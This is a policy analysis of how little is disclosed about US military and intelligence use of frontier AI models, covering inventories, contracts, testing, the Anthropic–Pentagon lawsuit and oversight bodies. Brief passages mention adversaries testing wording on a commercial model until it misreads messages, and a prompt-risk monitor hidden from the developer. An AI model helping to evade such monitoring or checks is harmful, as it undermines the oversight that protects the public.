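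### Classified networks and intelligence agencies

Far less is public about use on classified networks. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies will supply AI for two groups of networks, known as Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

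The announcement gives no contract values, model names or numbers of users. It describes what the companies will do, so it doesn't establish which models were already running. The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of models. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, and Reflection had not yet released a public model, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter asking the defense secretary for the full contracts.

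Intelligence agencies have mostly described their ambitions. The NSA's deputy director wants access to every model. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies. Neither statement includes figures for users, uses or tests.

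### Contracts

Contract records cover more of the Department of Defense's work. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. The department had 1,319 of them (76%), which made up $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion in total potential value (nearly 99%).

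The second percentage is a bad measure of frontier model use. A contract's potential value is the most that the government might eventually spend, and all agencies together had committed only $7.2 billion. The records also include every kind of AI, from logistics software to image recognition. In July 2025 the department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Fortune (2025). Even at their maximum value, the four agreements would total less than 1% of the $90.7 billion. Some frontier models are supplied through larger contracts with other companies, such as Palantir, but the totals don't list them separately.

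### An estimate of the missing entries

The use case is the most useful unit for comparison because civilian agencies must publish theirs. The number of contracts gives a rough estimate of how many use cases the Department of Defense has.

Agencies outside the department reported 3,611 uses for 2025 and held 424 of the AI contracts, or about 8.5 uses per contract. The ratio varies a lot between agencies, with 6.0 at NASA and 3.3 at the Department of Health and Human Services. Applying the lowest and highest of these ratios to the 1,319 defence contracts gives between 4,400 and 11,200 uses.

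Even if Congress repealed the department's exemption, many of those uses would stay out of the public file because they run on national security systems or are classified. There is no good evidence on how many, so the estimate assumes that between a quarter and three quarters of them could appear in public.

The last step is to pick out frontier models. Roughly 4% to 8% of civilian entries name a frontier model or a product built on one, and the estimate assumes the same share for the military.

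| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per AI contract | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Uses at the Department of Defense | 4,400 | 11,200 |
| Share that could appear in public | 25% | 75% |
| Entries missing from the inventory | 1,100 | 8,400 |
| Share that names a frontier model | 4% | 8% |
| Missing entries that name a frontier model | 45 | 670 |

The existing inventory has perhaps 150 to 300 entries that name a frontier model. If the Department of Defense had filed under the rules for civilian agencies, its entries would make up an estimated 23% to 70% of the enlarged inventory, which is the share the exemption itself removes. Counting secret uses too raises the unlisted share of all government AI use to between 55% and 76%, but ordinary classification would hide those uses even without the exemption.

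The estimate's weakest assumption is that a defence contract leads to about as many listed uses as a civilian one. The average defence contract in the data could be worth nearly $70 million, compared with less than $3 million elsewhere, so each defence contract may well support more uses. But much of the money may pay for research, which the inventory mostly leaves out. The estimate also omits the CIA and any purchase too secret to appear in contract records.

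AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task with some independence, add another uncertainty. Staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them on GenAI.mil by June. Most presumably do routine work, and many must be near copies. But if 1% of 200,000 agents did a job distinct enough to need its own entry, they would add 2,000 entries, all based on frontier models. That is about three times the estimate's upper figure of 670 for frontier models, so the true number could be higher than the estimate allows.

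### What a civilian agency would have had to publish

Private companies don't have to list their uses of AI, so the fair comparison for an exempt agency is a civilian one. By that comparison, the exemption looks almost harmless for GenAI.mil. A civilian department with the same platform and its two million weekly users could report most of the activity under OMB's 20 common types of commercial use, in a short table of product names and licence ranges. The Department of Defense has voluntarily disclosed more than that by announcing which chatbots it offers, when it added them and how many people use them.

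The exemption hides more when a use is unusual or contested. FedScoop reported that the Administration for Children and Families, part of Health and Human Services, lists two AI tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Someone who lost a grant could learn from those entries that software may have flagged it, and could then request records. A military office that used AI to screen its grants would not have to list the tool.

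Inventory entries should matter most for high-impact uses, which make up about 12% of the civilian inventory. At the same rate, the missing defence entries would include between 135 and 1,030 high-impact uses. If the department also left the testing field blank as often as civilian agencies do, only about 40 to 300 of those entries would include any information about testing.

### Tests with no published result

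Government tests of frontier models either examine what a model can do before its developer releases it or check whether a model is fit for an agency's own work.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has at least four known public reports. If all four reports came from those evaluations, about one evaluation in ten led to a public report. Even if there are twice as many reports, four in five evaluations would have led to no public report. But one report can cover several evaluations, so the share of models with a published report may be higher.

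No results are known to have been published from the classified process that began in August, and the number of tests is secret. The government withheld 28 messages about early access from Protect Democracy. These messages show that officials treated at least one model as covered, but they could all concern one model or many.

Nobody outside the process can therefore tell which models released since August the government has tested. A model without a public government evaluation may still have gone through the classified review. A developer's system card doesn't settle the question either, because the developer may have chosen to leave out a government test or been required to keep it secret.

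| Tests | Known number | Public results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and its predecessor, to May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations | At least four reports |
| Classified review of unreleased models | At least one model | None known |
| Defense Department checks on Claude | Each new Claude model before operational use | None known |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department tests Claude. The department and its cloud suppliers test the security of each new model, then compare its responses to prompts that resemble real work with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these evaluations, but they are not outside review, because the department is the customer and runs them itself.

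Secrecy has removed less testing information from public view than these figures might suggest. No US rule required CAISI to publish, and its last known report on an unreleased American model dates from 2024. If officials had run the new process the way CAISI ran the old one, the public might have seen one report for every ten evaluations, probably about a Chinese model. Civilian agencies also do not have to publish the results when they test chatbots for their own staff. The larger loss is that outsiders no longer know roughly how much testing takes place. NIST gave a total in May, but there is no equivalent for the classified review.

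### Announcements, contract notices and leaks

Much of the public information about military use of frontier models came out without any AI law requiring its disclosure. Company announcements are the easiest source to find, but they can mislead about timing. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on 9 February, presented the deployment as under way, but staff could not use ChatGPT on the platform until 31 August. By contrast, the Department of Defense was using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, by March 2025, three months before the company announced it.

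Official press releases have a different weakness, because the department chooses which numbers to publish. Senator Warren complained that it had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success and had given Congress and the public no meaningful account of its plans, tests or safeguards. Her questions suggest what was still undisclosed in July 2026, including whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, whether AI helps to select targets, and how the department compares the accuracy of competing models.

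Contract notices are more reliable, because the government publishes them whether or not the news is good. They list a supplier and a maximum price, but usually not what the model will do. The office that awarded the four $200 million agreements said only that they would support AI agents in a "variety of mission areas". The notices also omit models that reach an agency inside another company's product.

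Leaks fill some of these gaps. Journalists covered the early stages of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic through unnamed people familiar with the talks, and The Information published a memo that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sent to staff. News reports in April 2026 revealed that the NSA had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Leaks come out sooner than annual inventories, but readers usually can't check them, and the people who supply them often want to influence a negotiation.

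### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The fullest public account of military use of a frontier model comes from a contract dispute. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage limits, but not the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force on its own.

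The department objected to letting a supplier limit lawful military operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them "in real time" if they needed an exception. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation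 and forbade military contractors to do business with the company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two different statutes, and has so far won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, a decision that Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported as striking down the blacklisting. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September. That court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a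 rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

### What the lawsuits made public

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military customers allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers were stricter. No inventory or press release had to include these facts, and neither California's law nor New York's would have required the company to publish the difference in terms.

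The ruling also shows how little a supplier can see of its model's use. Anthropic can't read the prompts that the department sends to Claude, and it has no technical means to enforce its usage limits, change a deployed model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Laws on developers are therefore less likely to make up for exemptions for agencies, because a developer can't report a dangerous incident to California if it never learns of it.

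Some of the new information concerned civilian agencies, which do file inventories. The court said that State, the Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and others cut off Claude within days of the president's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that involved Anthropic's models. The court also said that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Inventory entries have no place to record such refusals, so full reporting would not have revealed them.

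The judge's account does not give the number of military users or any test scores. It refers to an operation in which an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of the company's technology, but does not identify the operation or the executive.

The court was able to publish the general kinds of use, the contract limits and the method of testing in an open ruling, even though the customers were military and intelligence agencies. The Department of Defense could probably publish as much about its other suppliers without exposing an operation. It may not do so voluntarily, because Anthropic's information came out only after its relationship with the department had broken down.

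Lawsuits are also a very uneven source. The companies that accepted "lawful operational use" have had no similar dispute, so there is no comparable record of how the military uses their models. Gemini was the only chatbot on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, yet the public knows more about the military's use of Claude, which the dispute kept off the platform.

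## Oversight by legislators, inspectors, courts and cleared reviewers

Several official bodies can examine AI uses that agencies leave out of public inventories. In the United States, these are mainly congressional committees, the agencies' inspectors general, a privacy board and a surveillance court. Inspectors general have completed at least five reviews of AI in defence and intelligence agencies since 2022, but the public can read little of what they found about intelligence work. The privacy board has lacked a quorum since January 2025. European countries have their own intelligence overseers, and people can also take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights.

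### Congress

By law, the executive branch must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees authorise the Pentagon's programmes and can ask for classified briefings. In principle, these committees can ask about any exempt use of AI, although a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

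Legislators need to know enough about national security uses of AI to ask about them, but NSPM-11 requires no report to Congress on AI. In July 2026, Senator Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking the defense secretary for the full contracts with eight AI companies. Either the committee hadn't received them or it hadn't shared them with all its members.

Committees can hold open hearings and publish unclassified reports, but they rarely vote to release classified information. They also lack technical staff. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, the law professor who criticised the 2024 memorandum, lists small staffs, limited expertise and politics among the obstacles to congressional oversight of national security.

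However, the Pentagon has to send Congress more than 1,400 reports a year, and senior officials have encouraged staff to draft them with GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. This may be harmless in routine reports. But when Congress asks an agency to justify a decision, it does so partly to make an official think through the reasons, and an official who uses a chatbot's draft could skip that step.

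### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to whatever staff and records they consider necessary. The Department of War's Office of Inspector General reminded Pentagon officials of this in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The defense secretary can stop an inquiry to protect sensitive operations, but must explain the decision to Congress.

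In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Their offices have kept working. The NSA inspector general's office had only an acting head in early 2025, but it reported that the agency had not interfered with its work, withheld records or constrained its budget.

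The inspector general for the intelligence community made AI a subject for review in 2019, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). The public can read much more of some completed reviews than of others.

| Subject of the review | Date | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the NSA's signals intelligence | October 2022 | A copy in the Pentagon's FOIA reading room; the report itself is classified |
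| Language technology at defence intelligence agencies | August 2023 | The title; the report is classified |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | November 2024 | The report |
| The NSA's adoption of AI | By March 2025 | The three questions and one sentence of findings |
| Maven, a system that analyses images and video | February 2026 | A short summary; the report is classified |

Only one of the five was published as an ordinary report. That report, the DoD OIG's 2024 evaluation of an administrative office, found that some of the office's work was overdue.

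Inspectors announced the oldest of the reviews in August 2020, dropped it, and restarted it a month later as a joint project of the Pentagon's and the NSA's inspector general offices, according to Inside Defense. The resulting report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is classified, and the public can see only a notice saying so and a link to the reading room.

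Congress required the later NSA audit by law. According to the NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the auditors examined whether the NSA was adopting AI promptly and in line with official principles, whether it had carried out the AI provisions of the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 2023, and what was slowing adoption. They found that the NSA's governance of AI was "still evolving" and that the agency could strengthen its oversight. The published finding is too general for readers to judge how serious any problems were, because it could refer to a missing form or an untested system.

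Maven can use computer vision to detect and track people and objects in images from aircraft and satellites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the part that analyses imagery. The Pentagon's inspectors chose to review it without a request from Congress and worked with the NGA's own inspectors, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*.

The two offices then published different amounts of the result. The NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says that the NGA had made significant progress but had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop and maintain. It also gives the recommendation, which was to create such a process, with milestones. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation but replaces its text with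 "Report is Classified". The office says on its website that no redacted version is available.

The NGA's summary may leave out secret details of the recommendation, but the Pentagon's office could presumably have published the same few sentences. Neither office has told the public how often Maven mistakes one object for another. The inspectors may not have measured this, since they set out to assess how well the NGA had integrated the system.

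Inspectors at civilian agencies can be much more specific in public than those who review national security programs. The inspector general at Veterans Affairs found that the department had given clinical staff two chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, without proper oversight. According to FedScoop, this created risks for patients and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. By contrast, the public summaries of the NSA audit and the Maven review don't name any frontier model.

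An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began checking what officials had done about open recommendations from five earlier reports, two of them on quantum technology. If published, the findings could show whether the classified reviews had any effect.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) comes closest to outside review of American intelligence work. It belongs to the executive branch but is independent of the agencies it examines, and its members can read classified material. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct business.

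On 27 January 2025 the board announced that the White House had dismissed its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. This left one part-time member, Beth Williams (EPIC, 2025). Felten is a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical knowledge. LeBlanc told Hendrix in the interview *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot take board-level action without a quorum.

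Felten and LeBlanc sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Six weeks later, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In November 2026, James was still urging the judges to side with the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

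The board's staff still publish reports, under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. Their April 2026 report largely praised Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the report "a BethCLOB report".

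The criticism is fair about the board's structure, since a single member leaves nobody to dissent. But the staff have also criticised the agencies. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct the bureau's resources.

In October 2024, Faiza Patel wrote in Just Security that the board was examining national security uses of AI, and it later reported on facial recognition at airports. But its announcements from December 2025 to autumn 2026 include no review of AI. Some work may be classified. When the board was about to lose its quorum in an earlier crisis, its members rushed to finish several secret reports, including one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

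Even a full board would have a limited view, because its remit is counterterrorism. It could probably examine an AI tool that looks for terrorist suspects in intercepted messages, but not one the NSA uses to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges who approve surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only the government. The judges approve each target for some surveillance, but under Section 702 they approve the general rules and the agencies choose the targets. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reports nearly 300,000 such targets in 2024.

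The judges can ask how a tool works and appoint outside experts to advise them, but they see AI only when it affects surveillance that needs their approval. Deeks expects them to ask for a system's training data and error rates, but Patel doubts they would unless Congress required it. It is unclear whether the court has ever examined an AI tool.

Congress requires the government to review the surveillance court's important rulings for release. Redacted versions have shown how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules, but they are less useful when they come out late. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC sued in November 2026 over a Section 702 ruling whose release was by then more than two months overdue. Congress was deciding at the time whether to renew the law.

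### Overseers in Europe

European intelligence oversight bodies often have technical help. In Britain, judges working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approve the intelligence agencies' warrants, inspectors check how the agencies use them, and a statutory panel advises on technology. The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, can inspect the intelligence services' systems directly and publishes reports with the secret parts removed.

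In 2022 the CTIVD reported on tools that automatically search open sources, including leaked data, for information about people. The report named the kinds of tools and explained why Dutch law gave too little protection against them. It was more useful than anything the American inspectors have released about AI in intelligence work, and it didn't require the services to reveal their targets.

These bodies mostly check whether surveillance is lawful, so they may never look at a chatbot that an analyst uses to draft reports from information the service already holds. Parliamentary oversight can also be weak. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government the committee oversees, controlled them.

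The European Court of Human Rights has no inspectors and relies largely on what governments and applicants submit. But it can examine a secret surveillance law even if applicants can't prove that anyone spied on them, and its judgments are public. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it found that Britain's former rules on bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The case took almost eight years, so a ruling in a similar case about a frontier AI model would probably come after the model had been retired.

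*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) dealt with AI more directly. Moscow police had apparently used facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester on the metro. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law didn't require police to record their use of the technology. The European Court of Human Rights inferred it from the speed of the arrest and the government's failure to deny it, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. A court can sometimes make up for missing records by inference, but only if someone notices the technology's effect and brings a case.

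### The double black box

Deeks argues that AI creates a "double black box" by making national security decisions even harder to oversee. Secrecy already makes it hard to check whether these decisions are lawful, effective and justified. When the model is also opaque, even officials with full clearance may be unable to explain why it flagged one person and not another, so overseers who gain access to secret material may still not understand it.

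According to Patel's review, a government lawyer may struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it, and legislators may not know which failures to investigate because they may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI. The review adds that legislators may not want to investigate, since many in both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. The NSA audit supports this, because Congress asked as much about the speed of adoption as about control.

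The published record supports the argument about secrecy better than the argument about opaque models. The NSA and Maven reviews found weak governance and a missing process, which an inspector can discover by reading documents and interviewing managers. The public summaries don't suggest that inspectors failed because they couldn't interpret a model, but the inspectors may not have tried to interpret one, or the classified reports may describe such a failure.

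An overseer can also learn a lot about a model without understanding its inner workings. For example, an inspector could ask for the results of the Pentagon's tests of Claude, or repeat the tests with new prompts. This would show how often the model makes mistakes, which is usually what an overseer needs to know before an agency relies on it.

A good average error rate does not explain why software put a particular person on a watchlist, and it is little comfort to that person. The model's opacity is a problem in such cases even for a judge with security clearance. The best remedy may be to require an official to justify the decision with evidence other than the model's output.

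Deeks would have Congress do much of the oversight. She proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that requires presidents to report covert operations, and a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. Patel supports reports to Congress but says legislators would have to define which decisions or incidents to report, because a covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions.

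Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies will act as informal checks. Patel thought companies were unlikely to restrain agencies while lobbying to sell them AI. A few months later, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company could try, but also that it could be harmed for doing so, which may discourage others.

### Ways to release something

Most proposals for partial disclosure have been tried in a neighbouring field.

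In 2018, the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified report to Congress for the first time. The report disclosed improper searches of Americans' data and many breaches of network security rules, according to *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report*, an EPIC notice reposted by Dissent (2018). An inspector can therefore publish substantive criticism of a secret agency, and the single sentence on AI in 2025 reflects a choice as well as a legal limit.

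A law could require each summary to state what the inspectors tested and whether the system met the agency's own standard. The main burden would be staff time for writing and security checks. Inspectors might also soften a summary that they know the public will read. Patel suggested summaries of the high-impact inventories under the 2024 memorandum. President Trump rescinded that memorandum, so Congress would first have to require the inventories again.

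US intelligence agencies already publish yearly aggregate figures on surveillance. Nextgov reports that FBI searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These figures identify no targets, but they let outsiders see that searches fell by about 90% in 2024 and ask why. PCLOB's staff suggested that some of the fall might reflect excessive caution, but privacy groups reject that explanation.

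An agency could publish its number of high-impact AI uses in the same way, with ranges where an exact total might help an adversary. This would take little work for an agency that keeps an internal list. Deciding what counts as one use is difficult, though, as NASA's sudden jump in the civilian inventory showed. Readers also couldn't tell from a count whether any of the uses is dangerous.

Each agency could publish a list of the exemptions it has claimed, with the clause it relied on and a general description of the use in each case. Inspectors general do something similar for their own work. The NSA inspector general's report has a section for reviews that the office closed without telling the public, and in early 2025 the office reported none.

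The same document shows how easily officials could defeat such a list with vague descriptions. One entry, "Evaluation of Agency Processes", reveals only that inspectors examined "certain processes and practices" and found them effective. A useful list would need a minimum level of detail, but for some entries that much detail would disclose that a programme exists. Agencies could send those entries to the intelligence committees and publish only how many there are.

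**Cleared outside testers.** Independent experts with clearances could test models in the settings where agencies use them. Of these proposals, only this one directly addresses the opacity of the models. JASON, a group of mostly academics, has advised the US government on classified science since 1960 and has published some of its reports. Deeks suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB).

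It would also be the most expensive option. Few people understand frontier models well, many of those people work for the companies that sell the models, and clearances can take months. The testers would need a guaranteed right to see systems and records, because an agency could otherwise choose what to show them. PCLOB's experience suggests that they would also need protection from dismissal, which the courts may not allow Congress to provide.

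If an exemption expired after a few years, an agency would have to ask Congress to renew it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act works this way. Congress renewed it for two years in 2024 and added reforms, mostly to how the FBI follows the rules. The FBI's searches fell sharply around the same time, though the reforms can't explain the whole fall because the FBI had already tightened its procedures. The deadline did give critics bargaining power.

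Expiry dates take up legislators' time and could interrupt useful work if Congress didn't renew an exemption in time. They also do little good when legislators have no new evidence. Congress is now considering Section 702 without a public version of the court's latest ruling on it, so an expiry date for an AI exemption should probably come with a report due several months earlier.

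## The case for exempting national security, premise by premise

Governments have rarely set out in one place why AI laws should exempt national security. At a meeting in November 2022, France's representative simply told other EU governments that they had to maintain the exclusion "at all costs", according to minutes that Investigate Europe obtained. But officials and their supporters have given reasons elsewhere, and together these make a serious argument:

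1. Publishing information about security agencies' AI would help adversaries.
2. Public duties would slow the adoption of AI, and national security requires fast adoption.
3. Other laws and internal oversight already control how agencies use AI.
4. General AI laws should therefore not apply to national security.

These premises concern whether a general AI law should cover national security at all, not EU governments' separate treaty argument about who may regulate it. Each is partly true. Together they justify a good deal of secrecy, but they give agencies much less reason to skip assessing and testing their AI.

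### What an adversary could learn

Knowing which model an agency uses could help an adversary considerably. Anyone can buy access to most commercial frontier models, so a foreign intelligence service could test wording on the same model until it found some that the model misses or misinterprets, then use it in its own messages. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, raises the related concern that even if a public register left out tools built for defence, as it easily could, an entry for the commercial or open-source model underneath could still be a risk if hostile readers got hold of it.

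How much publication would help an adversary depends on what an agency publishes.

| Information | What an adversary could learn | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| That a use exists | That the agency has AI for some task | Weak for office work, strong if the programme itself is secret |
| Its purpose | Which targets or methods interest the agency | Weak for a broad category, strong for details |
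| The model | Which product to practise against | Moderate, but weak if the supplier has already announced the contract |
| Test results | How far the agency can rely on the model | Moderate for an overall score, strong for results on particular tasks |
| Known weaknesses | How to deceive or disable the system | Strong until someone fixes them |

The main objection is that governments already publish some of this information without obvious harm. The Pentagon has named the companies that supply AI for its classified networks. Patel points out that the US government has released surveillance court opinions about programmes it had long hidden, and infers that it could publish more about national security AI than people commonly assume. The Department of Homeland Security has many security duties and still publishes an AI inventory.

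The Department of Homeland Security is an imperfect example, though. It and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, according to *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026). A defender of the exemptions could reply that publishing the inventory is harmless only because it leaves so much out.

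Defenders can also reply that a regular list is riskier than an occasional release, because an adversary can compare one year's list with the next and notice when an agency drops a tool. This is a real concern if entries are detailed, but much less so if an entry reveals only that an intelligence agency uses a chatbot to draft documents, which any foreign service would assume.

### Whether public duties slow adoption

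In NSPM-11, the White House says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI while America's competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. It orders agencies to update their purchasing so that national security staff no longer have weaker models than the public.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and leading critic of secrecy who described national security AI as a "double black box", accepts part of this argument. At a Carnegie Mellon University event, she said that the US and its allies "are going to need speed" and must be able to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can. Approval can also take up much of a model's useful life. If an agency takes three months to assess a frontier model, the developer may have replaced it by then.

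Some public duties delay deployment far more than others. An agency has to complete an impact assessment or a realistic test before it starts using a system, but it can write an inventory entry afterward. The entry takes staff time but doesn't hold up deployment. The argument about speed is therefore weakest as a reason to exempt agencies from public inventories, the duty that outsiders would miss most.

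The available evidence doesn't suggest that reporting stops agencies from adopting AI. The civilian inventory has kept growing, though partly because reporting has improved. GenAI.mil also spread quickly while OMB's safeguards for high-impact uses applied to the Pentagon's ordinary networks. But most people on the platform probably did routine work that needed no assessment, so its spread shows little about how long an assessment takes.

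The 2024 rules may have delayed some systems even though no example is public. Officials may have classified the examples, and a team that drops an idea because of the paperwork may leave no record. But a government that wants a permanent exemption because of such delays should be able to give the intelligence committees a few examples in private.

Exemptions also give agencies less protection from delay than they seem to. Cheverton calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous", because security agencies buy from the same market as everyone else, and rules on general-purpose models affect what that market offers. She worries that civilian rules could add cost and risk to defence projects, but advises defence officials to adopt civilian standards and risk assessment tools where they can, because this could save time and money.

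### Existing law and internal oversight

Military and intelligence agencies already have many rules to follow. The law of armed conflict covers AI in military operations, and constitutions and surveillance laws limit what agencies may do to people in their own country. Nguyen, the former NSA official, and Horowitz support making agency heads and commanders responsible for AI. Nguyen expects agencies to test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and disconnect it if it goes wrong. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Investigate Europe that the EU AI Act's exceptions do not make a use of AI lawful, because many national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights.

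Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, answered in the same article that most oversight begins only after someone has violated a person's rights. She added that government AI often affects vulnerable people, who may not feel able to complain or may not trust officials to take a complaint seriously. Her objection is strong because many of the requirements that AI laws add, such as testing and documentation, apply before deployment.

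Internal rules do require some of that work, but they succeed only if the people enforcing them respect limits on their own power, which is why Horowitz has doubts about this White House.

Defenders can reply that agencies have their own reasons to test AI carefully, since an unreliable model could get soldiers killed. That is persuasive for errors that harm the agency, but less so for errors that harm other people. If software wrongly flags a traveller as a suspect, the agency loses little, and the traveller may never find out why officials stopped them.

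Existing law also substitutes better in some settings than in others. The law of armed conflict doesn't cover an intelligence agency's recruitment software or a ministry's tool for vetting contractors. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, written during the negotiations and endorsed by seven other groups, argued that the Act's requirements were basic. They mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified, so applying them would not dictate a country's security policy. That seems right for the technical requirements, but less so for the Act's bans, which would rule out some surveillance methods.

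The claims about speed and existing oversight are hard to reconcile. If agencies already assess their AI as thoroughly as a general law would require, applying that law should cause little extra delay, so a long delay would presumably mean that agencies are not doing something the law requires. Supporters could answer that two overlapping sets of rules waste time even when both are sensible. The obvious remedy is to let an agency's own assessment count under the general law, much as California can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

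### The argument against exemption

Critics of the exemptions make an argument of their own:

1. National security uses of AI can cost people their liberty or their lives.
2. People cannot challenge a use of AI that they don't know about.
3. Officials classify much more than security requires.
4. Mistakes stay uncorrected when only insiders can look for them.
5. AI laws should therefore apply to these uses, and the public should see at least some of the results.

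The claim about stakes is true of AI that helps to choose targets or watchlist suspects. Deeks also warned at Carnegie Mellon that a clash between two countries' automated cyber tools could escalate into a full conflict "almost accidentally". But most government AI does more routine work, even at the Pentagon, so high stakes justify strict duties for a minority of uses. High stakes can also support secrecy, because adversaries would gain most from information about the most important systems.

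### Challenging what people cannot see

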